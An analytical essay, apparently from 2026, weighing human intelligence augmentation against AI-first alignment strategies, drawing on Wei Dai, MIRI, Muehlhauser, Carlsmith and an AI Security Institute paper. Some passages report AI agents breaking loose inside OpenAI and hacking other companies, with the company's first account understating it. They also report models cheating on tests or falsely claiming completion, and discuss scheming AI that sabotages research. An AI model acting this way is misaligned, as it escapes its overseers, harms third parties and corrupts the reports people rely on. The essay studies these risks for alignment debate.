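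He is much warier of changing humans themselves. He lists the bioengineering of humans with nuclear technologies, space weapons and eugenics as areas where societies have set limits or declined to proceed. He notes that armies have not created genetically engineered supersoldiers, though they probably could. He also says that "human upgrades" by genetic engineering have huge potential benefits and immense risks.

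The precedent of restraint in human genetics is awkward for advocates of genetic augmentation. Aguirre uses it as evidence that societies can turn down a powerful technology, as he wants them to do with AGI. TsviBT needs societies to give up much of that restraint while adopting stricter restraint on AGI. His position is consistent if AGI is far more dangerous than genetic augmentation, but the public would have to change its mind about both.

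Aguirre's plan also has a gap, because it relies on people no smarter than they are today to keep AGI from being built for a very long time. TsviBT points out that nobody knows how to persuade almost everyone to refrain from building it for a century, and he thinks more brainpower is needed to find out. Tools might supply some of that brainpower, but they may not supply enough if the missing ideas require smarter people rather than better information, and neither writer can show which is needed.

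### Growing smarter without end

Aguirre leaves open the possibility that humanity will one day build AGI, after long study and a global discussion. Others see no need to plan for it. One reader, commenting on an essay about using AI systems to do alignment research, suggested that humanity could carefully keep making itself more capable, "like maybe forever". The essay's author agreed that people might get the benefits of superintelligence in other ways, but said he would count this as never building superintelligence, since he had meant superintelligent AI. The reader found that description unnatural, because the people would themselves become more and more artificial.

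The philosophical note *alignment is infinite* defends a similar view. It argues that nobody can work out in advance how to handle a new way of thinking. A bright person in 1900 could not have prepared for the internet, and mathematicians learned important things about Euclid's axiomatic method only two thousand years after Euclid. Because every large gain in intelligence will raise problems of this kind, the note concludes that nobody could write down a final solution to alignment and build it into a machine. It favors banning AGI and letting humanity become smarter itself, judging each new change with everything it has learned so far. It also argues that an artificial guardian that stays ahead of humanity indefinitely will probably never be a good idea.

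This argument is persuasive about the limits of planning, but it counts against rapid change more than against machines. An AI that improved slowly alongside people would give them the same chance to learn as they went. The note allows for such a partnership but describes it as very unlikely on the present course. By the same reasoning, a sudden jump in human intelligence to 7 SD above the mean should worry the note's readers too.

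Relying permanently on smarter humans also requires that nobody build superintelligence. Aguirre proposes a legal limit of 10²⁷ operations for training a model. He also cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI systems followed the same trend, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only about 10²³ in ten years. Aguirre accepts that a limit on computation would not stay useful for long at that rate. His proposal therefore suits people who want time to prepare for AGI better than those who want smarter humans to replace it permanently.

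The world would also remain exposed to other dangers. Some participants in the debate distinguish a step risk, which people run once when they make a transition, from a state risk, which they run every year they stay in a situation. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats carry a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent catastrophe each year. Over 50 years the total risk is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Waiting that long would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from superintelligence by about ten percentage points, and many who fear AI would accept that trade. Over 1,000 years, however, the total reaches about 86 per cent. If smarter humans were to be a permanent substitute for superintelligence, they would have to find ways to keep reducing these risks.

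In the LessWrong discussion, one participant feared that modern technology could make dictatorships impossible to overthrow, so more and more of the world would come under them during a long pause. The gene-editing entrepreneur replied that the world had been getting more democratic. He also thought that obedient AGI would lead to global dictatorship by default, because its builders have a strong incentive to make it serve them. Neither claim has much evidence, but the exchange shows that a pause cannot be assumed to be safe.

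Augmentation might even lead to the AI it was meant to replace. The critical essay on the "biosingularity" argues that society would want to monitor and correct enhanced minds, as researchers now try to do with AI. Neuroscience good enough for that would also let engineers copy the brain's methods in software. The essay therefore concludes that enhanced humans transform the world before AGI does in only a narrow range of futures.

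This objection applies mainly to methods that, unlike embryo selection, depend on understanding the brain. But millions of geniuses would presumably learn a lot about brains and computers, whatever method produced them.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026 AI systems began to make discoveries of the kind that advocates had hoped to get from human geniuses. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample takes very little time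 to check.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach. But in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

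These results badly weaken the claim that human geniuses could provide the same benefits about as quickly. Some of the best mathematicians in history had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years. A child conceived today with the best possible genes would turn 20 in about 2047, giving AI systems two more decades to improve.

AI's results in mathematics may overstate its ability in other fields, though, because a computer can check a proof in Lean, whereas a cancer drug needs years of trials and no program can certify a political judgement. Human geniuses might still do better than AI at work that is hard to check, but the substitution strategy depends on that advantage lasting for decades, and the past year gives little reason to expect that it will.

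The same results also weaken the case for building superintelligence, because people obtained them without it. If governments could stop AI development at its present level, scientists would still have systems that can prove major theorems. Some of these systems may already be too general and autonomous to count as tools in Aguirre's sense, and each success gives investors another reason to continue. But if a halt held, existing AI could provide part of the abundance that TsviBT expects from augmented people before any of them had grown up.

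## Smarter humans first, so that they can build AI safely

Under the augmentation-first strategy, people would use a halt to AI development to make humans smarter, and those smarter humans would then decide whether and how to build a superintelligence. Unlike proponents of the substitution view, proponents of this strategy usually assume that humanity will eventually want superintelligence.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, set out the basic argument in 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where TsviBT used to work, came to a similar conclusion after about two decades of trying to solve alignment with people as they are.

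### Wei Dai's two thresholds

Dai assumed that humanity will eventually want at least one "Friendly" superintelligence, an older term for an aligned one. Without one, he thought, an unfriendly superintelligence would probably appear or civilisation would collapse, since a world with nothing smarter than ordinary humans seemed unlikely to last for billions of years. People could build a safe AI directly or improve human minds first, and the better choice depends on how hard safe AI is to build. If building it takes at least ten people with an IQ of 200, for example, there is little point in starting before they exist.

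Dai's main argument compares the lowest level of ability at which people can build any superintelligence with the lowest at which they have a real chance of building a safe one. Humans seemed to him barely smart enough, at best, to build an unsafe one. It would be surprising if the two levels were the same, so humans are probably not yet smart enough to build a safe one. Dai offered this as a partial explanation of his own intuition and asked other readers for theirs.

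He also thought that the risk of building an unsafe superintelligence by accident first rises and then falls as the builders become more able. People of low ability can't build one at all, and people of very high ability can make it safe. If *B*(*s*) is the chance that builders of ability *s* produce a superintelligence, and *F*(*s*) is the chance that it is safe if they do, the risk of an unsafe one is *B*(*s*) × (1 − *F*(*s*)). Dai gave no figures, but some invented ones show the shape:

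| Builders' ability | Chance they build a superintelligence | Chance it is safe, if built | Chance they build an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Just past the first threshold | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Somewhat higher | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Much higher | 98% | 80% | 20% |
| Higher still | 99% | 98% | 2% |

If humans are only just able to build a superintelligence, they are probably on the rising part of the curve, where a small gain in ability makes an accident more likely. The augmentation strategy therefore needs either a gain large enough to take people past the peak or a delay in AI work until they have passed it.

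Dai suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, whose IQ he put at 180 or more, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they grew up. He also mentioned enhancing living people with drugs or surgery, and emulating brains and then enhancing them in software. If one of these projects ended in disaster, he expected human values to keep at least some influence over the future.

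The argument from coincidence is sound but limited. Anyone who can build a safe superintelligence can build a superintelligence, so the threshold for building a safe one can't be lower than the threshold for building one at all. But the gap could be small. Building a bridge that stands takes more knowledge than building one that falls down, and ordinary engineers have that knowledge. Dai's thresholds also treat ability as a single quantity, although more researchers, more time or better experiments might make up for a lack of it.

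One reason to expect a large gap, TsviBT argues, is that good outcomes are narrow targets. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to look after the patient afterwards. Similarly, a pile of nuclear material that melts down is much easier to make than one that produces usable power. TsviBT concludes that extra brainpower should increase people's capacity for great good more than for great harm. These examples make a gap plausible but don't show how many IQ points it would take to cross it.

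Events since 2011 have supported one half of Dai's claim, that ordinary humans can build very powerful AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, updated December 2025) says that the institute's researchers could not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

In 2011 Yudkowsky still favoured working on safe AI directly. He had written that if AI proved much harder than enhancement, such work would do no harm. Dai replied that it could do harm if unsafe AI is about as hard as enhancement and safe AI is much harder, because it would take resources away from enhancement and might help someone else build unsafe AI. In 2018 MIRI, concerned about the second danger, began keeping most of its new results private by default.

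### Enhanced philosophers

Dai still supports the strategy. He prefers to pause AI development and genetically enhance human intelligence. The enhanced people would work on AI safety, including what he calls metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people can make progress on them. They could then hand the remaining philosophical questions to a superintelligence, or decide for themselves what to do next.

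This emphasis comes from his own reasons for wanting superintelligence. When he first heard of it, he hoped it would solve his favourite philosophical problems, and then wondered how he could make sure its answers were correct. Engineers can test a bridge design by loading a model until it breaks, but nobody has a comparable test for a theory of ethics, so people might act on an answer from a machine that is persuasive but wrong.

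Dai also worries about mistakes by the builders. He had been arguing since 2004 against MIRI's original plan to build a safe superintelligence itself, and he asked Yudkowsky how anyone would catch the errors of the only philosopher on a team. He would be more comfortable, though still worried, if thousands of world-class researchers examined a design over years or decades, as cryptographers do before a new encryption standard is adopted. More intelligence would help such a review, but the review would also need openness and time, which a small team in a race would not have.

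### How MIRI came to favour augmentation

MIRI began with nearly the opposite view. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It concentrated on mathematical theory from 2013 and started a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this programme had largely failed.

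By 2023 Yudkowsky was summarising his advice to humanity as "back off and augment", rather than back off and solve alignment with a clever theory. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers would not solve alignment in a few years, and that a sane planet would shut down AI development and work on human enhancement. If he could write the laws, they would exempt AI trained only on biology and not on internet text. He called enhancement a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long shot, and doubted there would be enough time for genetic engineering.

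Yudkowsky has also said that time alone would not be enough. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a LessWrong post, quotes his guess that a community of unaugmented researchers with a hundred years to work would settle on "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end. People who want an ordinary pause expect researchers to use the extra years well, but Yudkowsky expects them to fail however many years they have, unless they also become more capable.

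MIRI published a new strategy in January 2024 that put policy and public communication ahead of research. According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity should enhance human minds, for instance by uploading them, and leave technical alignment to the smarter people who resulted. They opposed attempting it at humanity's current level of cognitive ability. Other staff had different levels of hope for this plan.

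According to the footnote, enhancement also has a practical advantage. Regulators may find it hard to tell when AI research has become safe to resume, whereas enhancement is far less risky and its success is easier to recognise. This advantage is real, but it mostly postpones the difficulty. Someone would still have to decide whether the enhanced researchers' AI design was safe, though with better advisers.

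In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues mainly for an international ban on further AI progress. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Book Review* that they expect the ban to last for decades and only "weakly suggest" using that time to enhance people for safety research.

The book's online supplement discusses augmentation in more detail. *Why would making humans smarter help?* describes it as the most promising of several possible ways forward after a shutdown. It says the idea deserves far more investment, but whether the plan would work remains very uncertain. A large number of augmented researchers would need years or decades, so the plan depends on a halt and could not win a race against AI companies. The supplement also invites people who dislike augmentation to support the ban anyway and argue about the rest later.

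### Alchemists and Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who believe they have solved alignment are not much more likely than others to have solved it, though they don't consider the problem unsolvable. They compare present researchers to alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold, which nuclear physicists can now do in tiny amounts, should feel different from merely believing that one knows, but the alchemists could not tell the difference and reliably fooled themselves.

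Another page of the supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, applies this to the safety plans of AI companies. Half a dozen plans could all fail, though people naturally assume that at least one has a chance. If alchemists in the year 1100 had proposed half a dozen ways of making gold, none would have worked, because the whole field lacked the necessary knowledge.

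Chemists eventually learned from centuries of failed alchemy, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake. They don't expect to be able to rely on warning signs either, and give the example of the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. In July 2022 its passengers heard a loud bang, and its sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company had no theory for interpreting the reading, so it kept diving. In June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard.

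Instead, they want the ability to get a hard problem right mainly by thinking. Their example is Albert Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, correct for their own biases and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields.

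Many AI researchers would prefer to have AI solve alignment. The supplement objects that an AI able to do this would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that humans have no way to check whether its proposal is safe. A LessWrong commenter wrote that enhancement is the biology problem of making people with presumably decent values more intelligent, while building an artificial alignment researcher is the computer science problem of giving decent values to something that is presumably intelligent already.

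Yudkowsky and Soares call the enhancement they want modest, because the researchers would only need to be smart enough to design a superintelligence, not become one. It may not be modest by biological standards. Another commenter guessed that a method that raises an average adult by 2 or 3 SD might add only 0.2 or 0.3 SD for people already at 6 SD. If that is roughly right, improving today's best researchers could be much harder than turning average people into very clever ones.

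### An illustration with reviewers

A calculation shows why the ability to reject bad ideas matters so much. Suppose that reviewers consider 10,000 proposals for aligning a superintelligence, of which 100 are sound. If they accept 90 per cent of the sound proposals and 30 per cent of the unsound ones, they accept 90 sound proposals and 2,970 unsound ones, so only about 3 per cent of the accepted proposals are sound. If they instead accepted just 1 per cent of the unsound proposals, they would accept 99 of those, and about 48 per cent of the accepted proposals would be sound.

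In general, if a share *p* of proposals is sound and reviewers accept a share *a* of the sound ones and *b* of the unsound ones, the chance that an accepted proposal is sound is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The same formula allows a comparison of different improvements:

| Change | Proposals that are sound | Sound ones accepted | Unsound ones accepted | Chance an accepted proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
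| None | 1% | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| Reviewers never miss a sound proposal | 1% | 100% | 30% | 3% |
| Ten times as many proposals are sound | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Reviewers reject nearly all unsound proposals | 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| Both of the last two changes | 10% | 90% | 1% | 91% |

Getting better at recognising good ideas makes almost no difference here, while getting better at rejecting bad ones helps more than a tenfold improvement in the proposals. Even so, having only 48 per cent of accepted proposals turn out sound is terrible if failure kills everyone. To reach 95 per cent when 1 per cent of proposals are sound, the reviewers could accept only about one in every 2,000 unsound proposals. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares set such a high standard, that people who expect to succeed actually do.

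The figures are invented, and the example assumes that every proposal is either sound or unsound and that people build accepted proposals without further testing. It also assumes that better reviewers still recognise 90 per cent of the sound proposals, although in practice stricter reviewers might reject more of them. Finally, it assumes that the unsound proposals don't become more convincing, which is doubtful because augmented people would write proposals as well as review them, and a very clever person's wrong idea could be unusually hard to refute.

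An easier remedy in this example is to use more reviewers instead of smarter ones. Suppose that four ordinary reviewers judge each proposal and all four must approve it. If their errors are independent, they will accept about 66 per cent of the sound proposals (0.9⁴) and 0.8 per cent of the unsound ones (0.3⁴). About 45 per cent of accepted proposals will then be sound, almost as high a share as with the much better reviewers.

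The comparison with alchemists is partly an argument that this would fail, because alchemists shared the same false assumptions and asking three more of them would have added very little. The case for augmentation is much stronger if today's researchers also tend to make the same mistakes. That seems plausible in a young field where nobody can run the decisive experiment, but it is hard to measure.

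### Is ability what limits alignment?

The strategy rests on three premises, each open to serious doubt: that the obstacle to alignment is a lack of ability, that people cannot correct their errors afterwards, and that augmentation would improve the particular skills alignment work requires.

Alignment research may be short of time and money rather than ability. One LessWrong commenter argued that the field is only a few years old, has had a small budget and is probably about as hard as machine learning or physics. Others replied that researchers can easily measure whether an AI has become more capable but often can't tell whether it has become safer, so money buys less progress on safety. MIRI's failures are some evidence that the problem is hard, but weaker evidence that it is beyond human ability, since MIRI is one small organisation with unusual methods.

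*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate from August 2026 in which Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at several AI labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, indicated that he strongly disagreed. Yudkowsky's claim was about institutions, so better organisation might help as well as greater intelligence.

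Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, takes a position between these two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he wrote that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but that he remains very worried about future ones. Lawfare, a site on law and security, lists the difficulty of alignment as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

Augmentation can be decisive only if alignment is too hard for present researchers but not for people two steps beyond Einstein. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, the supplement's appeal for collaborators, suggests that even if alignment is too hard for them as well, smarter people might still reduce the danger through better treaties, professional rules and social norms. Nobody knows how wide this range of difficulty is or whether alignment lies within it.

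### Could people learn from their mistakes?

TsviBT explains the second premise by distinguishing tasks that allow many attempts from tasks that allow only one. People who don't care about safety can keep trying to build AGI, learning from every failure short of catastrophe. But people who want a good outcome may get only one try at the system that matters, so they need theory and foresight.

The events of 2026 are mixed evidence on this. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. People survived these failures and investigated them, which is how engineers normally learn. But the public didn't hear about them until the end of July, and OpenAI's first account understated them. A much more capable system might have left no time for an investigation.

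A lot therefore depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Alexander says he doesn't understand why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a single AI to go from harmless to dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. If the change is gradual, each generation of AI provides evidence about the next, and the reviewers in the example would have test results to use. Ordinary researchers might then manage. If the change is sudden, their experience with weaker systems could mislead them, and the case for much better foresight is stronger.

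### Would the gains reach the right skills?

The third premise seems the weakest, because the plan needs people who are very good at noticing their own errors, and high intelligence does not guarantee that. Isaac Newton, as gifted as any scientist in history, worked on alchemy for decades. Einstein spent much of his later life on a unified theory of physics that never succeeded. The supplement itself repeats the saying that science advances "one funeral at a time", because established scientists cling to their theories.

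A LessWrong commenter gave the more recent example of supersymmetry, an elegant theory that would have solved several problems in particle physics. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence for it, but the collider has found none. The commenter argued that even brilliant people need data to eliminate wrong assumptions, so a theory of alignment that nobody had tested on a superintelligence would probably be wrong too.

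Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they want people beyond Einstein's level. But no such people exist to study, so the claim that self-knowledge improves sharply at that level is a guess. It might be better to train the skill directly. In his 2023 interview with Patel, Yudkowsky suggested using brain scans and neurofeedback to show people a light whenever they reasoned backwards from what they wanted to be true. That might help a researcher more than ten extra IQ points, if anyone could make it work.

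Augmented researchers could at least check their judgement before relying on it. They could make predictions in unfamiliar fields where the answers would soon be available, and see whether they were right as often as they expected to be. If they weren't, that would be a strong reason not to trust them with alignment. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because alignment is hard precisely in that researchers can't quickly find out whether they are right.

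## AI first: the case against waiting for smarter humans

Supporters of an AI-first strategy want researchers to work directly on safe AI without waiting for smarter humans. They can hold this view without objecting to augmentation itself, since they may expect it to come too late or to be much easier once safe AI exists. In the 2000s they imagined human researchers designing a safe AI by hand, but many now want AI systems to do most of the alignment research.

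### The 747 and the bird

Yudkowsky now wants smarter humans first, but he used to argue for building AI first. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he compared augmentation to inflating a bird and AI to building a Boeing 747. He wrote that if AI is the easier project, waiting for augmented humans could be fatal.

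Birds do not scale up well. If a bird with a one-metre wingspan grew 60 times larger in every direction, to roughly the wingspan of a 747, its wing area would increase by a factor of 3,600 (60²) and its weight by a factor of 216,000 (60³). Each square metre of wing would have to support 60 times as much weight, and the bird could not fly. Aircraft designers avoid the problem with jet engines, metal and much higher speeds. A brain is similarly limited because it has to fit through a birth canal and run on food, while engineers can give a machine more processors or redesign it completely.

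The comparison contradicts Vinge's view that building on a working mind should be easier than building one from scratch, but it works best for very large improvements. An albatross is far bigger than a sparrow and still flies very well, and the researchers Yudkowsky now hopes for need only be one or two steps beyond Einstein.

In 2008 he objected to people who assumed that augmentation was easier and safer than friendly AI and powerful enough to affect existential risk, though he did not claim to be sure that friendly AI was easier or safer. He argued for starting on AI at once because of the consequences of being wrong. The early work would do no harm if augmented people arrived first, but if AI turned out to be easier, anyone who had waited would have nothing ready when somebody else built an unsafe one. He saw only a small range of possibilities in which deliberately holding back could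 help.

Dai's reply widens that range, because safe AI may be much harder to build than unsafe AI:

| Order of difficulty, easiest first | Likely effect of working on safe AI now |
|---|---|
| Augmentation, then any kind of AI | Little, because augmented people arrive first and take over the work |
| Safe and unsafe AI about equal, then augmentation | Good, because safe AI may come before unsafe AI |
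| Unsafe AI and augmentation about equal, then safe AI | Possibly harmful, because it takes resources from augmentation and may speed up unsafe AI |
| Unsafe AI, then augmentation, then safe AI | Too slow to succeed unless governments halt AI, and possibly harmful |

Only the second row clearly favours the AI-first strategy. The first row now looks very unlikely, since AI systems prove famous theorems and nobody has produced a strongly augmented person. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic also gives Dai's worry some support. Both started with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe or beneficial, and both now build some of the world's most powerful systems. Other companies might have reached the same point soon afterwards, so it is hard to say how much difference these two made.

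Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he might "switch jobs" if he learned of an augmentation technique that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter. He has since come to favor augmentation because he lost hope that present-day humans could solve alignment, not because such a technique appeared. In 2023 he still called augmentation a long shot.

### Muehlhauser's five considerations

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led MIRI, listed five considerations about augmentation and gave a quick verdict on each. He said these were only his current views and that some colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with parts of them.

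1. Safe AI might require a large team of people with IQs above 200, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unsafe AI in a few more decades through computing power and trial and error. Muehlhauser doubted this. He thought that people in the lower range could work out safe AI in 50 to 150 years if they studied the right problems and didn't have to race against builders of unsafe AI.
2. Safety researchers might gain an advantage by keeping an augmentation technique to themselves. He thought this would be very hard, unless the technique had a drawback that only dedicated people would accept, such as a 10 per cent chance of cancer.
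3. Augmentation would probably spread widely and speed up economic growth and science. He leaned, with regret, towards the view that slower growth gives safe AI a better chance, and he gave this consideration the most weight.
4. Smarter people might also be more rational and better at philosophy, so more of them would recognise the danger of AGI and respond sensibly. He was not convinced that this effect would be large.
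5. Augmentation might make the designers' understanding more important in AI development, compared with hardware and accumulated knowledge. He agreed, but doubted that it would change the outcome.

The first verdict is closer to the augmentation-first position than it looks. Fifty to 150 years without a race would require a very long halt to AI development, which people who want augmented researchers also ask for. Muehlhauser's estimate suggests that augmentation might be unnecessary during such a halt, but not that ordinary researchers could manage without one.

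If ordinary clever people did fail, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill rather than a lack of IQ. He wasn't confident that those skills keep improving beyond an IQ of about 140, and he cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how IQ and rationality can diverge. He also knew too many people with high IQs who thought that building an AI that maximises Kolmogorov complexity would be a success. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Random noise scores very high, so such an AI might well fill the universe with static.

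This is anecdotal, and Muehlhauser's evidence in the other direction was no better. He took it as a good sign that atheism increases with IQ above 140, but a reader pointed out that the study he cited only compared the most prestigious scientists with other scientists. Another reader took a middle position, arguing that a pill that raised everyone's IQ by 50 points would not by itself make the world more rational, but would make people better students of a course in rationality. If so, augmentation and training would work best together.

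The second consideration drew some odd suggestions. One reader proposed that MIRI pay for its employees to use genetic selection technologies once they became available, so that people who cared about safe AI would be among the first to use them and could raise their children to care about it too. The plan would take decades, and the children might choose other careers. Another reader argued that secrecy rarely works, drives participants away and worsens power struggles among a project's leaders.

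### Letting AI do the alignment research

Muehlhauser compared ordinary human researchers with augmented ones, but most of the current argument is about using AI systems as researchers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for doing so in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He worries that AI systems will greatly speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on humans, who are slow and few. In that case, the necessary safety work won't be finished in time unless there is little of it.

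Carlsmith's goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet this definition, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build. If humans could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build an alignment MVP and let it help them. There may also be cases in which humans can build an alignment MVP but need its help to build an aligned superintelligence.

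The logic is sound, but it concerns what people could do rather than what they are likely to do. A company might wrongly believe it had built a safe AI researcher and rely on that system's advice. Carlsmith recognises that many objections to automation are really about this danger.

The danger depends partly on how well people can check the work. Carlsmith distinguishes between research that aims to raise a measured score, normal science that tests claims with experiments or mathematics, and conceptual research that people have to judge mostly by thinking about whether an argument is right. Much capabilities research is of the first kind. A lot of alignment research is normal science, but some is conceptual, and people have a poor record of agreeing on conceptual questions.

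He would therefore automate experimental alignment research first and use it to find out when AI can be trusted with conceptual work. For example, researchers could train an AI on easy tasks, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and look for patterns in how well its behaviour carries over. They would then use those patterns to predict its behaviour on tasks that nobody can check. The tests would provide evidence for that prediction, but it would still be an extrapolation.

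An AI that secretly wants power might also sabotage the research or hold back good ideas, which researchers call scheming. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming. If future models do scheme, he says, people should first look for a different plan, though they might still get some useful work from such models if they could check it rigorously. He also warns that a company may simply not spend enough time, money or computing power on safety. He therefore wants AI development to slow down as well, even though he doubts governments will agree on a long global pause.

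A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a reason why more effort might not be enough. Companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue or by the output of chips and electricity, but must rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. They can also recover from failed capabilities research and try again. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, in which case AI labour would widen the gap that Carlsmith wants it to close.

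### Why would enhanced humans do better?

Carlsmith accepts that even safe AI researchers at the level of the best humans might fail to solve alignment. Humanity could then refrain from building superintelligence or turn to what he calls enhanced human labour, which he broadly supports if pursued ethically and cautiously. But in a footnote he asks those who prefer that route why enhanced humans would do any better if those AI researchers could not solve the problem.

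One argument for waiting is that augmented humans would be smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares want people beyond Einstein's level, whereas an alignment MVP might only match today's best experts. However, safe AI researchers could work faster and in far greater numbers, and they might help build slightly smarter AI researchers that are also safe. Greater intelligence is therefore a reason to wait for augmented humans only if improving people is easier than building those smarter, safe AI researchers.

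The better answer is that people have more reason to trust enhanced humans than AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", because the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Carlsmith agrees that enhancement might preserve human values by default, whereas building an alignment MVP requires some success at giving AI those values. But he is asking about a case where someone has already built a safe AI researcher. The difference in trust is therefore a reason to doubt that anyone can build one, but it doesn't explain why a safe one would fail.

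The remaining disagreement is largely about whether companies can build trustworthy AI researchers. Someone who expects them to succeed has little reason to wait for augmented humans, but anyone who expects the systems to be untrustworthy, even if brilliant, has a strong reason to look for another source of talent.

Yudkowsky and Soares are in the second group. They think such an AI would be dangerous, and they also doubt that a company could train one to be good only at alignment, because the trainers don't know the right answers and so can't reliably reward them. For the same reason, nobody could tell whether a finished proposal was safe.

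Carlsmith quotes a version of this objection from Yudkowsky, who says that for ten years effective altruists have been unable to decide whether he or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is right about the problem, although both are honest humans. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect people to do better at judging "aliens who are possibly lying". He makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, because there people can see whether the results are good. This leaves room for AI to help with at least one important part of alignment.

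The objection about danger is less conclusive than the one about checking. Alignment research may not require a single AI with long-term goals and broad knowledge of its situation. Carlsmith suggests that systems given narrower, short-term tasks might do much of this research. It is unclear whether such systems could supply the new ideas that Yudkowsky and Soares think are missing.

### Convincing mistakes without any lying

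AIs that do alignment research could mislead people even if they are honest. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, who strongly disagreed with Yudkowsky's claim that alignment is beyond current institutions. Their concern is therefore not confined to people who think the problem is too hard for humans.

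They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what a test on a weaker or safer system shows about a powerful one, since nobody can safely test whether the powerful system would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. Training on human approval makes the problem worse, because it removes the errors people notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

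Another such task is combining pieces of evidence that share a weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs five safety tests, each with a 20 per cent chance of passing a dangerous AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that the AI passes all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. But suppose that all five depend on the same assumption, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and that every test is useless if it is. The chance of passing all five is then

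0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 5 per cent,

which is more than 150 times as high. A thousand extra tests that depended on the same assumption would not bring it below 5 per cent. AI researchers are especially likely to share assumptions, because copies of one model have the same training and the same internal settings.

Bowkis and colleagues also point to failures in existing systems. When a coding task was impossible, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. Impossible tasks are an unusually harsh setting. These failures are also fairly easy to catch, but in alignment research people may not know which tasks the AI has failed.

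Augmented humans would also share assumptions, and they too might make arguments that ordinary people can't follow. But unlike AIs, they would not be near-identical copies, and they would not have been trained on millions of examples of what reviewers approve of. They could also help review research by AI, so the two strategies can sometimes be combined.

### How well AI does AI research in 2026

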